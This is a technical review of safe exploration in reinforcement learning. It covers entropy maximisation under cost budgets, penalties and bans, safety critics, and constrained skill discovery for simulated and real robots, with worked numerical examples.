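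## Constrained entropy maximisation and a budget for unsafe states

Choosing which differences count can remove an agent's reward for entering a dangerous area, but it gives the agent no reason to stay out. To give it one, designers have to mark the unsafe states and then penalise time spent there, limit it with a budget, or forbid it. Without any of these measures, an agent that maximises state entropy in the ten-state example spends 10% of its time in the one hazard.

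### Penalties, budgets and bans

Suppose the designers subtract L·p from the state entropy, where p is the share of time the agent spends in the hazard and L is the penalty. The agent can leave the hazard as easily as it entered. Shifting a little more time into the hazard raises the entropy at a rate of ln((1 − p)/(9p)), and it pays to keep shifting time until this rate has fallen to L. The best share is therefore

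p = 1/(1 + 9e^L)

This is 1.5% for L = 2 and 0.07% for L = 5. No finite penalty brings it to zero, because the rate grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the first few visits always add more to the objective than the penalty subtracts. Adding 2.3 to a large L cuts the share to about a tenth of its value. Keeping the agent out for all but one step in a million requires a penalty of 11.6.

A budget instead caps the time spent in the hazard, for example at 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. Entropy keeps rising until the hazard's share of the time reaches 10%, so the best policy uses all 25 steps. A penalty of L = 1.47 gives the same result, because the formula then gives the hazard a 2.5% share.

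A ban removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices. In *Guardian* (2025), an external rule sets which actions are permitted in each state, and the policy can choose only those. If the rule forbids the move into the hazard, the agent never goes there. When actions have uncertain results, the rule has to forbid every action that might end in the hazard, and someone has to know which actions those are.

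| Rule | Share of time in the hazard | Unsafe steps in 1,000 | State entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 | 2.303 |
| Budget of 25 steps in 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 | 2.259 |
| Penalty L = 2 | 1.5% | 15 | 2.242 |
| Penalty L = 5 | 0.07% | 0.7 | 2.202 |
| Ban | 0% | 0 | 2.197 |

In this example a penalty and a budget are interchangeable, but a penalty that works in one world can fail in another. Suppose the vase has one intact arrangement and nine broken ones, and the agent can bring about any of them at any time. A penalty of L = 2 leaves the vase broken 55% of the time, and L = 5 leaves it broken 5.7% of the time. If the designers instead distinguish 99 broken arrangements, L = 5 leaves it broken 40% of the time. With a budget of 2.5%, the vase is broken 2.5% of the time however finely the designers describe the damage.

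Massiani and colleagues found a way to avoid the risk that remains when agents that maximise action entropy are trained with a penalty for failure. Once the penalty exceeds a certain finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as it would be if failure were forbidden. Designers can therefore train a robot with a penalty above this threshold and then have it always take its most likely action. This is less useful for coverage, because a robot that always makes the same choice in a given state may lose much of the variety it was trained for.

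### How CEM keeps to a budget

Yang and Spaan designed their algorithm, CEM (short for constrained entropy maximisation), to find the policy with the highest state entropy among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most d. The agent receives a cost signal but no task reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes (20 in the experiments) and add up the cost of each.
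2. Raise the weight on cost, ω, if the average total is above d. Lower it if the average is below d, but never below zero.
3. Adjust the policy to increase its state entropy minus ω times its expected cost. Stop once the state distribution has moved a set distance from the one that produced the data, because the estimates become unreliable further away.
4. Discard the data and start again.

The update in step 2 is

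ω ← max(0, ω + λ · (average cost − d))

where λ is a step size. With d = 25 and λ = 0.01, an average cost of 125 raises the weight by 1, and an average of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The weight plays the same role as the penalty L, but the designers don't have to guess it. For a budget of 2.5%, the equivalent penalty is 1.47 in the ten-state example and 5.9 for the vase with nine broken arrangements.

Steps 2 and 3 measure cost differently. Step 2 uses the undiscounted total, because real limits, such as the capacity of an electric car's battery, apply to total use regardless of timing. Step 3 uses discounted cost, because totals over long episodes vary too much for stable learning. Yang and Spaan show that the two measures lead to approximately the same solution if episodes are much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps. This is 100 steps for their discount factor of 0.99, and their episodes lasted between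 300 and 1,200 steps.

Estimating the entropy is harder than estimating the cost. The entropy formula needs each state's share of visits, but a robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state. CEM takes its solution from MEPOL, the algorithm that Mutti and colleagues published in 2021. For each of N sampled states, MEPOL finds the distance to the k-th nearest other sample and computes the volume V of a ball with that radius. About k of the N samples lie in the ball, so the density there is roughly k/(N·V). The entropy estimate is the average of

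−ln( k/(N·V) )

over all the samples, plus a correction that depends only on k.

Suppose a robot records 1,000 positions on a floor, and the fourth-nearest neighbour of one of them is 5 cm away. A circle with that radius has an area of 0.00785 m², so the estimated density is 4/(1,000 × 0.00785) = 0.51 per square metre, and this position contributes −ln 0.51 = 0.67 to the average. If all the positions were twice as far apart, each would contribute ln 4 = 1.39 more. The entropy estimate can be negative because it uses densities, which can exceed 1, rather than probabilities, and its value depends on the units.

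The method needs no explicit model of the state distribution, so it can handle many dimensions. Mutti and colleagues ran it on a grid world with 200 dimensions. MEPOL also reweights each sample by how likely the updated policy would have been to produce it, so one batch of data can be used for several updates. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) goes further and computes a policy from data that any other policies have collected. This could spare a robot some new accidents, although the method maximises only state entropy, with no safety constraint.

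### Five environments with unsafe areas

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten random seeds in each. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives the cost limits and episode lengths.

| Environment | Numbers in the state | What is unsafe | Steps per episode | Cost limit | Limit as a share of steps |
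|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | a hazard in the middle of the map | 1,200 | 10 | 0.8% |
| MountainCar | 2 | driving too far to the left | 400 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| CartPole | 4 | moving the cart out of a set region | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| PointGoal | 36 | eight hazard areas | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| CarButton | 56 | the wrong button, fixed hazards and moving obstacles | 500 | 25 | 5% |

The CEM paper compares CEM with three other methods. MEPOL maximises state entropy without regard to cost. SAC-λ-RF maximises action entropy under a cost limit. SAC-λ-IR adds a reward for reaching states far from their nearest neighbours.

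MEPOL explored very widely in every environment but broke the cost limit. Both SAC-λ methods learned to stay within the limit. They raised state entropy considerably in MountainCar and CartPole, but not in the other three environments. Only CEM combined wide coverage with an average cost below the limit.

Yang and Spaan also mapped the states that the final policies visited in the three simpler environments. MEPOL covered both the safe and unsafe areas. CEM covered the safe area well, but the SAC-λ methods left much of it unvisited, especially in BasicNav and CartPole.

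The SAC-λ results fit the argument Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues make in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) that rewarding random actions can make a cost limit harder to meet. They trained teams of agents on shared tasks under cost limits, rewarding varied observations instead of varied actions. Their agents matched or outperformed the usual methods on the tasks and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50%.

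Whether a policy counts as safe in these experiments depends on the limit. In PointGoal and CarButton, a policy can spend one step in twenty in an unsafe state and still pass. In the ten-state example, an allowance of 5% lets the agent get 84% of what it could gain from the hazard. The cost also covers only the dangers that the designers thought to include. Yang and Spaan describe a vase in PointGoal that the robot should avoid, but the configuration file that Yang prints enables a cost for the hazards and lists none for the vase.

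### Three kinds of guide

CEM limits the cost of the finished policy but not the cost incurred while learning it. Yang, Simão and colleagues therefore train the exploring agent in a laboratory or simulator where accidents are acceptable (*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, 2023). *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reserves the term "safe exploration" for methods that keep every intermediate policy safe, as well as the final one. Yang states in *Propositions accompanying the dissertation* that an agent without prior knowledge cannot be guaranteed to stay safe while it learns.

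Yang, Simão and colleagues then use the trained explorer to guide a second agent, the student, which learns the actual task. Their framework pulls the student's policy towards the guide's while the student is unsafe, and lets the guide take over when the student starts to act dangerously. They prove that a guide that meets its cost limit in training will also meet the new task's limit, provided that the same behaviour has the same expected cost in both tasks and the new limit is no lower.

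Yang and Spaan used this framework to test how much the guide's quality matters. The student had to reach a goal in PointGoal or press the right button in CarButton.

| Guide | Trained with | Task reward | Safety while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-exploring | MEPOL | rose quickly | no clear improvement on learning alone |
| Over-cautious | SAC-λ-RF | worse than learning alone | safe throughout |
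| Balanced | CEM | rose quickly | within the limit |

Safety alone is not enough, since the over-cautious guide kept the student away from the experience it needed. Yang and Spaan switched off the over-exploring guide's ability to take over, because handing control to an unsafe guide would not have helped. Its poor safety record therefore reflects both its own behaviour and the lack of this mechanism.

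### When one visit is a catastrophe

CEM's limit applies to the average over episodes. In MountainCar, the limit is an average of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. A policy meets it if the cart strays for one step in half of all episodes, or for 50 steps in one episode out of a hundred. The difference between these policies matters little if straying only means crossing a line, but if every visit to an unsafe state destroys the cart, the first policy destroys it fifty times as often as the second.

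The difference is largest when the hazard is a trap. Suppose the hazard in the ten-state example is absorbing, episodes last 100 steps, each step in the trap has a cost of 1, and the average cost per episode is limited to 1. As in the case without a limit, the agent can enter the trap on the last step of every episode or on the first move of a few episodes, here about 1%. Both policies can have the same cost and state entropy, but the first wrecks the robot a hundred times as often.

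Designers can avoid this by counting each wreck against the limit instead of each step. With a limit of 0.01 wrecks per episode, the best policy enters the trap on its first move in 1% of episodes, because entering early gives the most time there per wreck. A stricter limit of 0.001 still leaves a 63% chance of at least one wreck in 1,000 episodes, so the limit has to be zero if even one is unacceptable.

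Yang's dissertation warns that limiting only the expected cost can be hazardous, and proposes limiting the *conditional value at risk* instead, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. Suppose 95 of 100 episodes cost nothing and five cost 500. The average is 25, the same as if every episode cost 25. Over the worst ten episodes, the average is 250 in the first case and 25 in the second, so limiting this measure to 50 rules out the first. Yang developed the method for agents with a task reward, and CEM still limits the average.

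This measure doesn't correct a badly chosen cost. If the cost is 1 per step in the trap, an agent that enters on the last step of every episode has a cost of 1 even in its worst episodes, while an agent that enters on the first move in 1% of episodes has a cost of 99 in its worst 1%. A limit on cost in the worst episodes would favour the first agent's policy, which wrecks the robot in every episode.

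### A limit that holds for the final policy

Because CEM keeps adjusting the weight on cost, successive policies can swing from one side of the limit to the other. Yang and Spaan prove a bound on how far the final weight can be from the best one, but they assume that each round of training comes close to the best state distribution for the current weight, which is the difficult part. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) classes CEM as a heuristic method with no guarantee of reaching the global optimum.

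An earlier method by Ying and colleagues (2025) also adjusts a weight during training. It does have a guarantee, but only for the average over all the policies that training produces. If half of these policies have a cost of 50 and half have a cost of 0, they meet a limit of 25 on average, but the last one may be in the unsafe half. If the policies are neural networks, averaging their parameters generally doesn't produce a policy with their average behaviour.

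Wolf and colleagues instead keep a fixed penalty throughout training. Their method maximises

entropy − β · (amount by which the cost exceeds the limit)²

The penalty is zero as long as the policy meets the limit. In the ten-state example with a budget of 2.5%, the squared excess just above the budget is tiny, while the gain in entropy is not, so the best policy always goes slightly over. It spends 3.1% of its time in the hazard with β = 100 and 2.57% with β = 1,000. Designers who need the limit to hold strictly can set the formal limit a little below the real one.

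On average over the randomness in training, the last policy is guaranteed to have entropy within a chosen tolerance ε of the best possible under the limit, and a cost at most ε above the limit. The required number of runs grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so a tolerance ten times smaller requires about a million times as many runs. Wolf and colleagues expect that this rate can be improved, and their experiments worked with far smaller batches of runs than the theory prescribes.

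The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The policy is a *softmax*, a standard form that gives every action a probability above zero.
- The cost limit is a smooth, convex function of the agent's visits, and a small change in the visits corresponds to a small change in the policy's parameters.
- *Strong duality* holds, which means that some finite price for breaking the limit makes the priced problem's best value equal to that of the original problem.

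In the ten-state example with a budget of 2.5%, the Lagrange multiplier in the last assumption is 1.47. With a budget of zero, no finite multiplier is enough, so in that example the guarantee applies when the budget is positive but not when unsafe states are banned entirely.

Wolf and colleagues compared their method with a tuned version of Ying and colleagues' method in two simulations. The first was a small grid with four holes in the middle. The safety constraint assigned 50 to each step in a hole and −0.001 to every other step, and required the average to be at most zero. This amounts to a budget of about one step in a hole per 50,000 steps. The second was a cart with a hanging pole, and the cart had to stay within 2 units of the centre of its track. The agent received no reward for swinging the pole up, but it had to do so to cover the full range of positions and speeds.

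The researchers checked every policy from the last part of training, which gave 10,000 policies from ten seeds for the grid and 2,500 from five seeds for the cart.

| Share of late policies that | Wolf and colleagues | Ying and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: exceeded the limit by at most 0.1 | 97.21% | 65.33% |
| Grid: exceeded the limit by at most 0.01 | 92.43% | 51.01% |
| Cart: exceeded the limit by at most 0.1 | 96.89% | 70.03% |
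| Cart: exceeded the limit by at most 0.01 | 94.49% | 53.33% |
| Cart: kept the pole up for more than 60 steps | 86.11% | 41.64% |

In the grid, the new method's entropy was only slightly below that of an agent with no limit. But the tolerances are looser than they look. If the costs are averages over time, as the paper defines them, an excess of 0.1 corresponds to spending 0.2% of the time in holes, about a hundred times the budget. The cart's state is continuous, so the proof doesn't apply and the evidence is purely experimental.

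The cart policies also used their budget as the ten-state calculation predicts. Late in training, they moved the cart right up to the position limit, because a longer run-up brings the pole up sooner and leaves more time to cover other states.

The choice of β mattered less than the theory suggests. Once β was large enough to enforce the limit, increasing it further mainly slowed training. In the grid, training rounds rose from about 2,200 with β = 0.005 to 10,000 with β = 100. When the researchers cut the cost assigned to a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger β for similar results. The lower cost also relaxed the budget, from one step in a hole per 50,000 to about one per 2,000.

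### Matching a target distribution

A limit can refer to a reference policy instead of marked states. In another experiment, Wolf and colleagues trained a policy to steer a point to the centre of a square, then maximised entropy while limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy's state visits. As they raised the limit from 2 to 20 and then 200, the agent covered the square more evenly. With a trusted reference policy, designers could use such a limit to keep an agent near familiar behaviour without listing what is dangerous.

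Designers can also write down the visits they want and have the agent match them. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, train an agent to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its state distribution d to a target distribution p*. This amounts to rewarding each state with

ln p*(s) − ln d(s)

which is positive for states the agent visits less than the target prescribes and negative for those it visits more. With a uniform target, the objective reduces to state entropy. Lee and colleagues suggest that a roboticist could give dangerous states small target values, or learn the target from people's preferences.

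In the ten-state example, giving the hazard a small target value has the same effect as penalising it. If each of the nine harmless states has a weight of 1 and the hazard has a weight of e^−L, the hazard's share of the target is 1/(1 + 9e^L), which is the share that a penalty of L produces. A target lets the designers set this share directly, but an agent that matches a target of 1% still spends 1% of its time in the hazard.

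A target of zero bans a state, because ln 0 is minus infinity and a single visit outweighs any gain. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi et al., 2020) notes that in safety-critical applications it may be easier to specify that an expert never visits certain states than to provide full demonstrations. But if the robot's wheels can slip, every policy may carry some risk of entering the hazard. All policies then score minus infinity, and the objective can't rank a careful one above a reckless one. A very small positive target avoids this problem.

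With ρ = 1, the weighted coverage objective of Gu and colleagues minimises the divergence from the target to the agent's visits, the reverse of the direction in Lee and colleagues' objective. This makes the penalty for never entering a hazard much larger. If the hazard has a target of 1% and the agent never enters it, Lee and colleagues' objective falls short of its best value by only ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats. The loss is infinite under Gu and colleagues' objective, as it is under the divergence that Hazan and colleagues' agents minimised.

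Mutti and colleagues had trouble reproducing state marginal matching. They tried it as a comparison for MEPOL and could not get it to do significantly better than random actions. Its safety is also hard to judge from its target distribution alone because, like Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, it produces a mixture of policies. If the target gives a hazardous state a 1% share, that share may come from a few policies that spend most of their time there.

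## Skill discovery with a stated list of unsafe states

A cost budget such as CEM's covers a single policy. An agent that learns skills ends up with many, and people later combine them in sequences that may never have come up in training. A skill that is safe when the robot starts from rest may be dangerous right after another skill. In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), Kim, Kwon and colleagues aimed to train skills that stay safe in any such sequence. In their simulation, a robot called AMBIDEX uses two arms with 14 joints in total to handle a box on a table. They listed five unsafe conditions and trained a neural network to predict when one of them was coming.

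### Predicting accidents

The network is a *safety critic*, which Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues had introduced in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). An ordinary critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, while a safety critic estimates the risk of an accident. It starts from an indicator I(s), which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in every other state, and it satisfies the recursive equation

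Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · average of Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor. In an unsafe state, Q is 1. In a safe state, it is the average risk one step later, slightly discounted.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and a push has a 50% chance of sending the box out of reach. If the box stays within reach, the robot stops and the danger is over. The push has a risk of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. An action one step earlier that always leads to this push has a risk of 0.490. The risk estimates spread backwards this way from the accident to the actions that cause it, so designers only have to mark the accident. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that this is much easier than listing causes in advance, since anyone can see that a robot has fallen or dropped something.

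The discount makes the estimate lower than the chance of an accident in an episode. A constant risk of 0.1% per step adds up to 26% over 300 steps, but with γ = 0.99 the critic's value is 0.09. The critic also treats all accidents alike, so a joint that turns too fast for one step counts as much as a lost box. Once the state is unsafe, Q is 1 whatever the robot does next, so the critic gives it no reason to get out quickly.

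Kim and colleagues train the policy to maximise

Q_skill(s,a,z) − λ · (Q_safe(s,a) − ε)

averaged over skills and visited states. Q_skill is the expected skill reward, Q_safe is the safety critic's estimate, and ε is the level of risk the designers accept. The weight λ works like CEM's weight on cost, rising until the average risk is within ε. For example, a hard push might have a skill value of 10 and a risk of 0.30, and a gentle push a value of 8 and a risk of 0.02. The robot prefers the hard push until λ exceeds 2/0.28 = 7.1.

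Because ε limits an average, some skills can be much more dangerous than others. With ε = 0.02, one skill in fifty could have a risk of 1 if the rest had none. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by forbidding every action whose predicted risk is above the threshold, and their agent keeps using the critic while it learns new tasks. Kim and colleagues use the critic only to train the skills, so nothing checks a finished skill's actions before the robot carries them out.

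### A reward for distance

The skill reward came from Park and colleagues, whose half-cheetah had learned to roll. It is *distance-maximising*, meaning that larger changes of state earn more:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here φ is a neural network that maps each state to a point, and the label z is a direction. The reward is positive when the point moves in that direction. The network cannot place two points further apart than their states are, so the agent can earn a large reward only by changing the state a lot. Over an episode with one skill, the rewards add up to the point's net movement in the skill's direction, so pushing a box away and back earns nothing in total. This reward keeps growing with distance, unlike DIAYN's, which stops growing once a skill is recognisable.

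Kim and colleagues gave φ only the box's position and orientation, so the robot gets no reward for moving its arms alone. It can get more reward by pushing the box further, even beyond its own reach.

Another way to measure distance is to assign larger values to changes that the agent's current skills rarely produce, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) do in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. Their simulated robot arm learned to move an object, while earlier methods had taught it mostly to move its own gripper. But a change can be rare because it is difficult or because it is destructive, and the measure doesn't distinguish the two.

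Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Periodic Skill Discovery* that distance-maximising methods find only "hard-to-achieve" behaviours because they always maximise deviation. METRA, for instance, measures distance by the number of steps between states and strongly favours fast movement. Periodic Skill Discovery rewards the agent for repeating a movement with a set period, so a slow gait can receive as much reward as a fast one.

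### Five conditions and 16,000 simulations

Kim and colleagues marked a state as unsafe if any of these held:

1. A joint was beyond 95% of its physical limits.
2. A joint was turning faster than 10 radians per second, or about 1.6 turns per second.
3. A contact force of 100 newtons or more, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object, was acting on the robot.
4. One of the robot's hands was moving faster than 2 metres per second.
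5. The box was outside the robot's reach.

The robot can usually undo the first four by slowing down or easing off, but the fifth is irreversible until someone resets the simulation. An episode counts as unsafe if any of the five occurs, and the *safety rate* is the share of episodes in which none does.

The researchers ran 16,000 simulations in parallel. In each 300-step episode, the robot performed three randomly chosen skills for 100 steps each, so it practised moving from one skill to another. Training took less than 12 hours on one graphics processor.

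The critic learned from the accidents in these simulations. If one episode in ten went wrong, a single round would produce 1,600 accidents. The safety rate levelled off early in training, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the amount of data and the increasingly varied experience that the skill reward produced. Srinivasan and colleagues likewise note that a critic needs examples of unsafe actions during pretraining, and they used an algorithm that rewards action entropy to generate them. A diversity reward that leads the agent into danger is therefore helpful in a simulator, but the same training on a physical robot would require real accidents.

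### What the constraint changed

The constraint kept the box within reach and forces below the 100-newton limit, while skills learned without it constantly pushed the box out of reach and exceeded the limit. Lower values of ε gave higher safety rates.

The final skill reward did not correlate significantly with the safety rate. This is surprising, because keeping the box nearby should limit how much reward a skill can earn for distance. Kim and colleagues don't expect this result to hold for other rewards, constraints or robots.

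They also ran the finished skills in ways that differed from training. Changing how long each skill ran before the next one hardly affected the safety rate. Running episodes beyond 300 steps lowered it gradually, but it stayed above 90%. Longer episodes would lower the rate even if the risk per step stayed constant. For example, if 97% of 300-step episodes were safe, 91% of 900-step episodes would be. At a 90% safety rate, the robot breaks at least one of the five limits in one episode out of ten.

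Kim and colleagues then gave the robot three tasks: turning the box to a target orientation, moving it to a target position, and doing both at once. A second policy learned which skill to run at each moment. It earned reward only for bringing the box closer to the target, with no separate term for safety. With unconstrained skills, the safety rate was close to zero on all three tasks. With constrained skills it stayed high, and the robot also learned faster and did better on the tasks. It outperformed a third robot too, which had no skills and learned each task together with a safety critic from scratch. (Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this last comparison is unfair, because the third robot had no pretraining.)

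Kim and colleagues suggest that the constraint speeds up learning by leaving fewer actions to search through, and note that Srinivasan and colleagues saw a similar effect. Another possible reason is that the list already contained useful information about the tasks. All three tasks require the box to be within reach, and a robot that has lost the box learns little more until the next reset. Kim and colleagues describe the requirement to keep the box within reach as task-specific, since it would not suit a task such as throwing. They didn't test which explanation is right.

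### URSA on a physical robot

All of this happened in simulation. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* presents URSA (Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition), which learns on the robot itself. Researchers at Imperial College London used it to teach a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, to walk in many different ways. They aimed for a varied set of gaits, each as good as possible. The robot also earned a reward for walking forwards while upright, so URSA isn't a pure coverage method.

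In URSA, a skill is a target for the robot's average behaviour. For example, the target (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) could mean keeping the two left feet on the ground 80% of the time and the two right feet 30%, which might look like a limp. In the main experiment, a neural network instead compressed the robot's joint angles and torso height into two numbers, and each skill was a target for their averages.

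The robot stores up to 4,096 pairs of these numbers from states it has visited. Once the store is full, the algorithm discards whichever pair is closest to its neighbour each time a new one arrives, which keeps the stored pairs spread out. Every 250 steps (12.5 seconds), the robot picks a new target near one of the stored pairs and tries to match it while walking forwards as well as it can.

The researchers defined the safe states by hand. They measured how upright the robot was and counted a state as safe if the measure was above 0.7. Unsafe states never enter the store. Each skill z also has its own constraint: from any state s, the expected discounted cost C(s,z) must be zero or less, where the cost at each step is

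c = 0.7 − uprightness

Kim and colleagues' constraint lets safe skills offset dangerous ones. URSA's constraint prevents this, but it still lets safe moments offset dangerous ones within a skill. If uprightness runs from 0 for an overturned robot to 1 for a level one, a level step counts as −0.3 toward the constraint and an overturned step counts as 0.7. A skill could then spend 30% of its discounted time upside down and still meet the constraint.

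In a second experiment, the skills were targets for forward speed and turning speed. This time the cost was zero in safe states and positive in all others, so walking upright could not make up for a fall. The definition of safety was also stricter, requiring posture scores above 0.7 for the torso, hips, upper legs and lower legs.

Another network sets the weight on the constraint, between 0 and 1, for each state and skill pair. When the weight is close to 1, the policy is trained almost entirely to reduce the cost. As the weight falls, training puts more emphasis first on matching the target skill and then on forward speed.

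### Practising in a learned model

Most of the practice took place in a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the robot's state will change. While the robot walked and collected data, a computer used the model to simulate sequences of 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, and improved the policy from them. The critic for the cost learned from the same sequences and estimated the cost that would follow after they ended.

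A policy can try a bad movement in the model without damaging anything. But the model learns from the robot's real experience, and it is unlikely to predict falls accurately until the robot has fallen a few times. The training data therefore include the unsafe states that the store of skills leaves out. The robot also runs each new version of the policy with no separate check on its actions, so early mistakes happen on the real robot.

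Learning took five hours of data from the real robot, compared with 20 hours of training for the D'Kitty, which had no task reward. The researchers don't report how many times the robot fell, so it is unclear how well the constraint protected it while it learned. When the robot left its training area, a person had to bring it back.

The researchers set URSA to learn 512 distinct skills, but they did not check that it learned 512 distinct gaits. The gaits they show range from walking with the torso close to the ground to more agile movement. In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the methods they compared it with. However, the robot earned no reward for variety, and the researchers acknowledge that URSA can only build on behaviour the robot has already come across.

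They then disabled single joints or whole legs. The robot tried eight skills in turn, using each result to predict which one to try next. URSA outperformed the other methods in five of nine damage scenarios in simulation and three of five on the real robot, where the results come from two runs. Having many gaits to choose from helped with milder damage, such as a failed upper-leg joint. When whole legs failed in simulation, a method that had learned only eight skills, all nearly optimal, did better.

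These results suggest that varied skills can improve safety, since a robot that knows several ways to walk may still get home after a motor fails.

### Style, symmetry and penalties

In other recent work on four-legged robots, Cathomen and colleagues encouraged safe behaviour through the reward and set no limit on unsafe states. They added a "style" reward for a neutral, stable posture, with a weight that the operator can change, and fixed penalties for things like high joint torques. In simulation, the style reward cut the share of steps with unwanted thigh contact from 4.04% to 0.03%, shank contact from 0.75% to 0.12%, and torso contact from 0.46% to zero. The skills also became easier to tell apart, so in this case safety did not reduce diversity.

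They also used the robot's symmetry by adding a mirrored copy of every movement to the training data. This made the skills more even, so that a robot that learned to turn left also learned to turn right. It didn't speed up training, and it kept the robot from learning to lift individual feet.

The choice of skill reward still had a large effect on collisions. Cathomen and colleagues trained several sets of skills with style rewards and penalties. A second policy then used these skills to steer the simulated robot to a goal across rough ground. A run ended early if the torso hit something.

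| Reward for varied position and heading | Reached the goal | Torso collision | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN for both together | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| DIAYN for each separately | 4% | 0.1% | 96% |
| METRA for both together | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| METRA for each separately | 9% | 59% | 32% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for heading | 80% | 1% | 19% |

The skills trained only with DIAYN almost never led to a collision, but they rarely got the robot to its goal. Those trained only with METRA, the distance-maximising method, often led to collisions, although the rate for the joint version varied greatly between runs. The mixed set did well at both avoiding collisions and reaching the goal.

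In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills with three discriminators. One received the robot's speed and rate of turning, one its tilt, and one its joint positions and speeds. The skills covered 59% of the range of speeds and tilts. Skills trained with a single discriminator that received all of these inputs covered 22%, and most of them just held different poses.

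Cui and colleagues use fixed penalties for collisions, torque, vertical movement and other signs of rough motion. A fixed penalty deters a behaviour only if it exceeds the reward the agent can gain from it. The skill reward is the average over the three discriminators, so a skill that becomes recognisable by its tilt alone can gain up to ln(100)/3 = 1.54 per step. Each collision subtracts 1. A robot that leans on one knee to make its skill recognisable could therefore still gain reward overall if the other penalties were small, but a second point of contact would result in a net loss. Cui and colleagues report that the skills ran reliably on a real A1, but they don't report how often it fell or hit anything.

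### Harms missing from the list

All these methods depend on people to think of the dangers in advance. This caused problems when Cathomen and colleagues put a 10 kg box in front of their robot and added the box's position to what its skills should vary. The robot seldom learned to walk up to the box and then push it, and the pushing skills it did learn often relied on "unsafe, forceful collisions". In another test, with obstacles scattered over the ground, the robot explored but never learned to avoid them. Penalties and a style reward that had worked well for walking weren't enough once there were objects to hit.

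The safety critic doesn't protect objects that aren't covered by the list. Suppose a vase stands next to the box on AMBIDEX's table. If φ receives the vase's position, the robot earns a reward for knocking the vase away. If it doesn't, the reward neither encourages nor discourages breaking the vase, as with DADS. In both cases the critic correctly predicts that none of the listed accidents will happen, so making ε stricter doesn't help.

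A list can increase the time an agent spends in the hazards it omits. In the ten-state example, suppose that one of the nine states assumed to be harmless is also dangerous. An agent that maximises state entropy spends 10% of its time in that state. If the designers ban the hazard they know about, the agent divides its time among the nine remaining states, and the unlisted hazard's share rises to 11.1%. If five of the ten states are hazards and the designers ban four, the fifth hazard's share rises from 10% to 16.7%. The list is still worth having, because the total time in hazards falls from 50% to 16.7%.

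Listing outcomes instead of causes makes the problem smaller. The single condition that the box must stay within reach covers shoves, slips and throws, including ones the designers never imagined, because the critic learns what leads to the box going out of reach. But the list can't cover an outcome that nobody named, or one that the sensors or simulator don't register. If the box holds glasses, a simulator that models it as a solid block won't register that they broke. Wear is also easy to miss. A skill that presses against the robot with 99 newtons all day passes Kim and colleagues' test, even if the gears would fail within a month.

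A long list of conditions can also rule out useful skills. A rule that keeps the box within reach prevents the robot from learning to throw it. Rho and colleagues trained four-legged robots to cross obstacles, and the robots learned to jump off vertical walls. A strict rule about staying upright would probably have prevented them from learning this.

URSA suggests that robots could learn safety boundaries from data, which would help when conditions change. Someone would still have to judge which recorded states were unsafe.

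## Learning from people which skills to avoid

People may recognise a dangerous gait even if they could not write down what makes it dangerous. Several methods therefore ask people for examples or judgements instead of a list of unsafe conditions, and fit a model to the responses to score new behaviour. But a coverage objective sends the agent towards states unlike those it has already seen, where a model fitted to a few examples is least reliable.

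### Videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, use short videos. (This is a different team from the one that trained AMBIDEX.) Their method, DoDont, has two stages:

1. Label each pair of successive frames y = 1 if it comes from a "do" video and y = 0 if it comes from a "don't" video. Train a network p(s,s′) to predict the label, by minimising the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].
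2. Freeze the network and train the skills with the reward

r = p(s,s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Everything after p is the distance-maximising reward of METRA, which DoDont builds on. Suppose a running step moves φ by 0.8 in the skill's direction and a roll moves it by 1. If the network outputs 0.95 for the run and 0.1 for the roll, the run's reward is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the roll's is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the run gets the higher reward even though it moves φ less.

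Most experiments used four "do" videos and four "don't" videos. Kim and colleagues made the running videos by training an agent for over two million steps with the simulator's own reward for running. The experiments show that eight videos can convey what a good reward function contains, but the researchers still needed a reward function to make the running videos.

The DoDont experiments used a simulated cheetah, a four-legged robot and a robot arm in a kitchen. They mainly compared DoDont with METRA alone and with METRA multiplied by a hand-written score.

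| Test | "Do" and "don't" videos | DoDont | METRA alone | METRA with a hand-written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to run | running; random actions | ran upright, in all directions | four-legged robot mostly rolled | worked for the cheetah, not for the four-legged robot |
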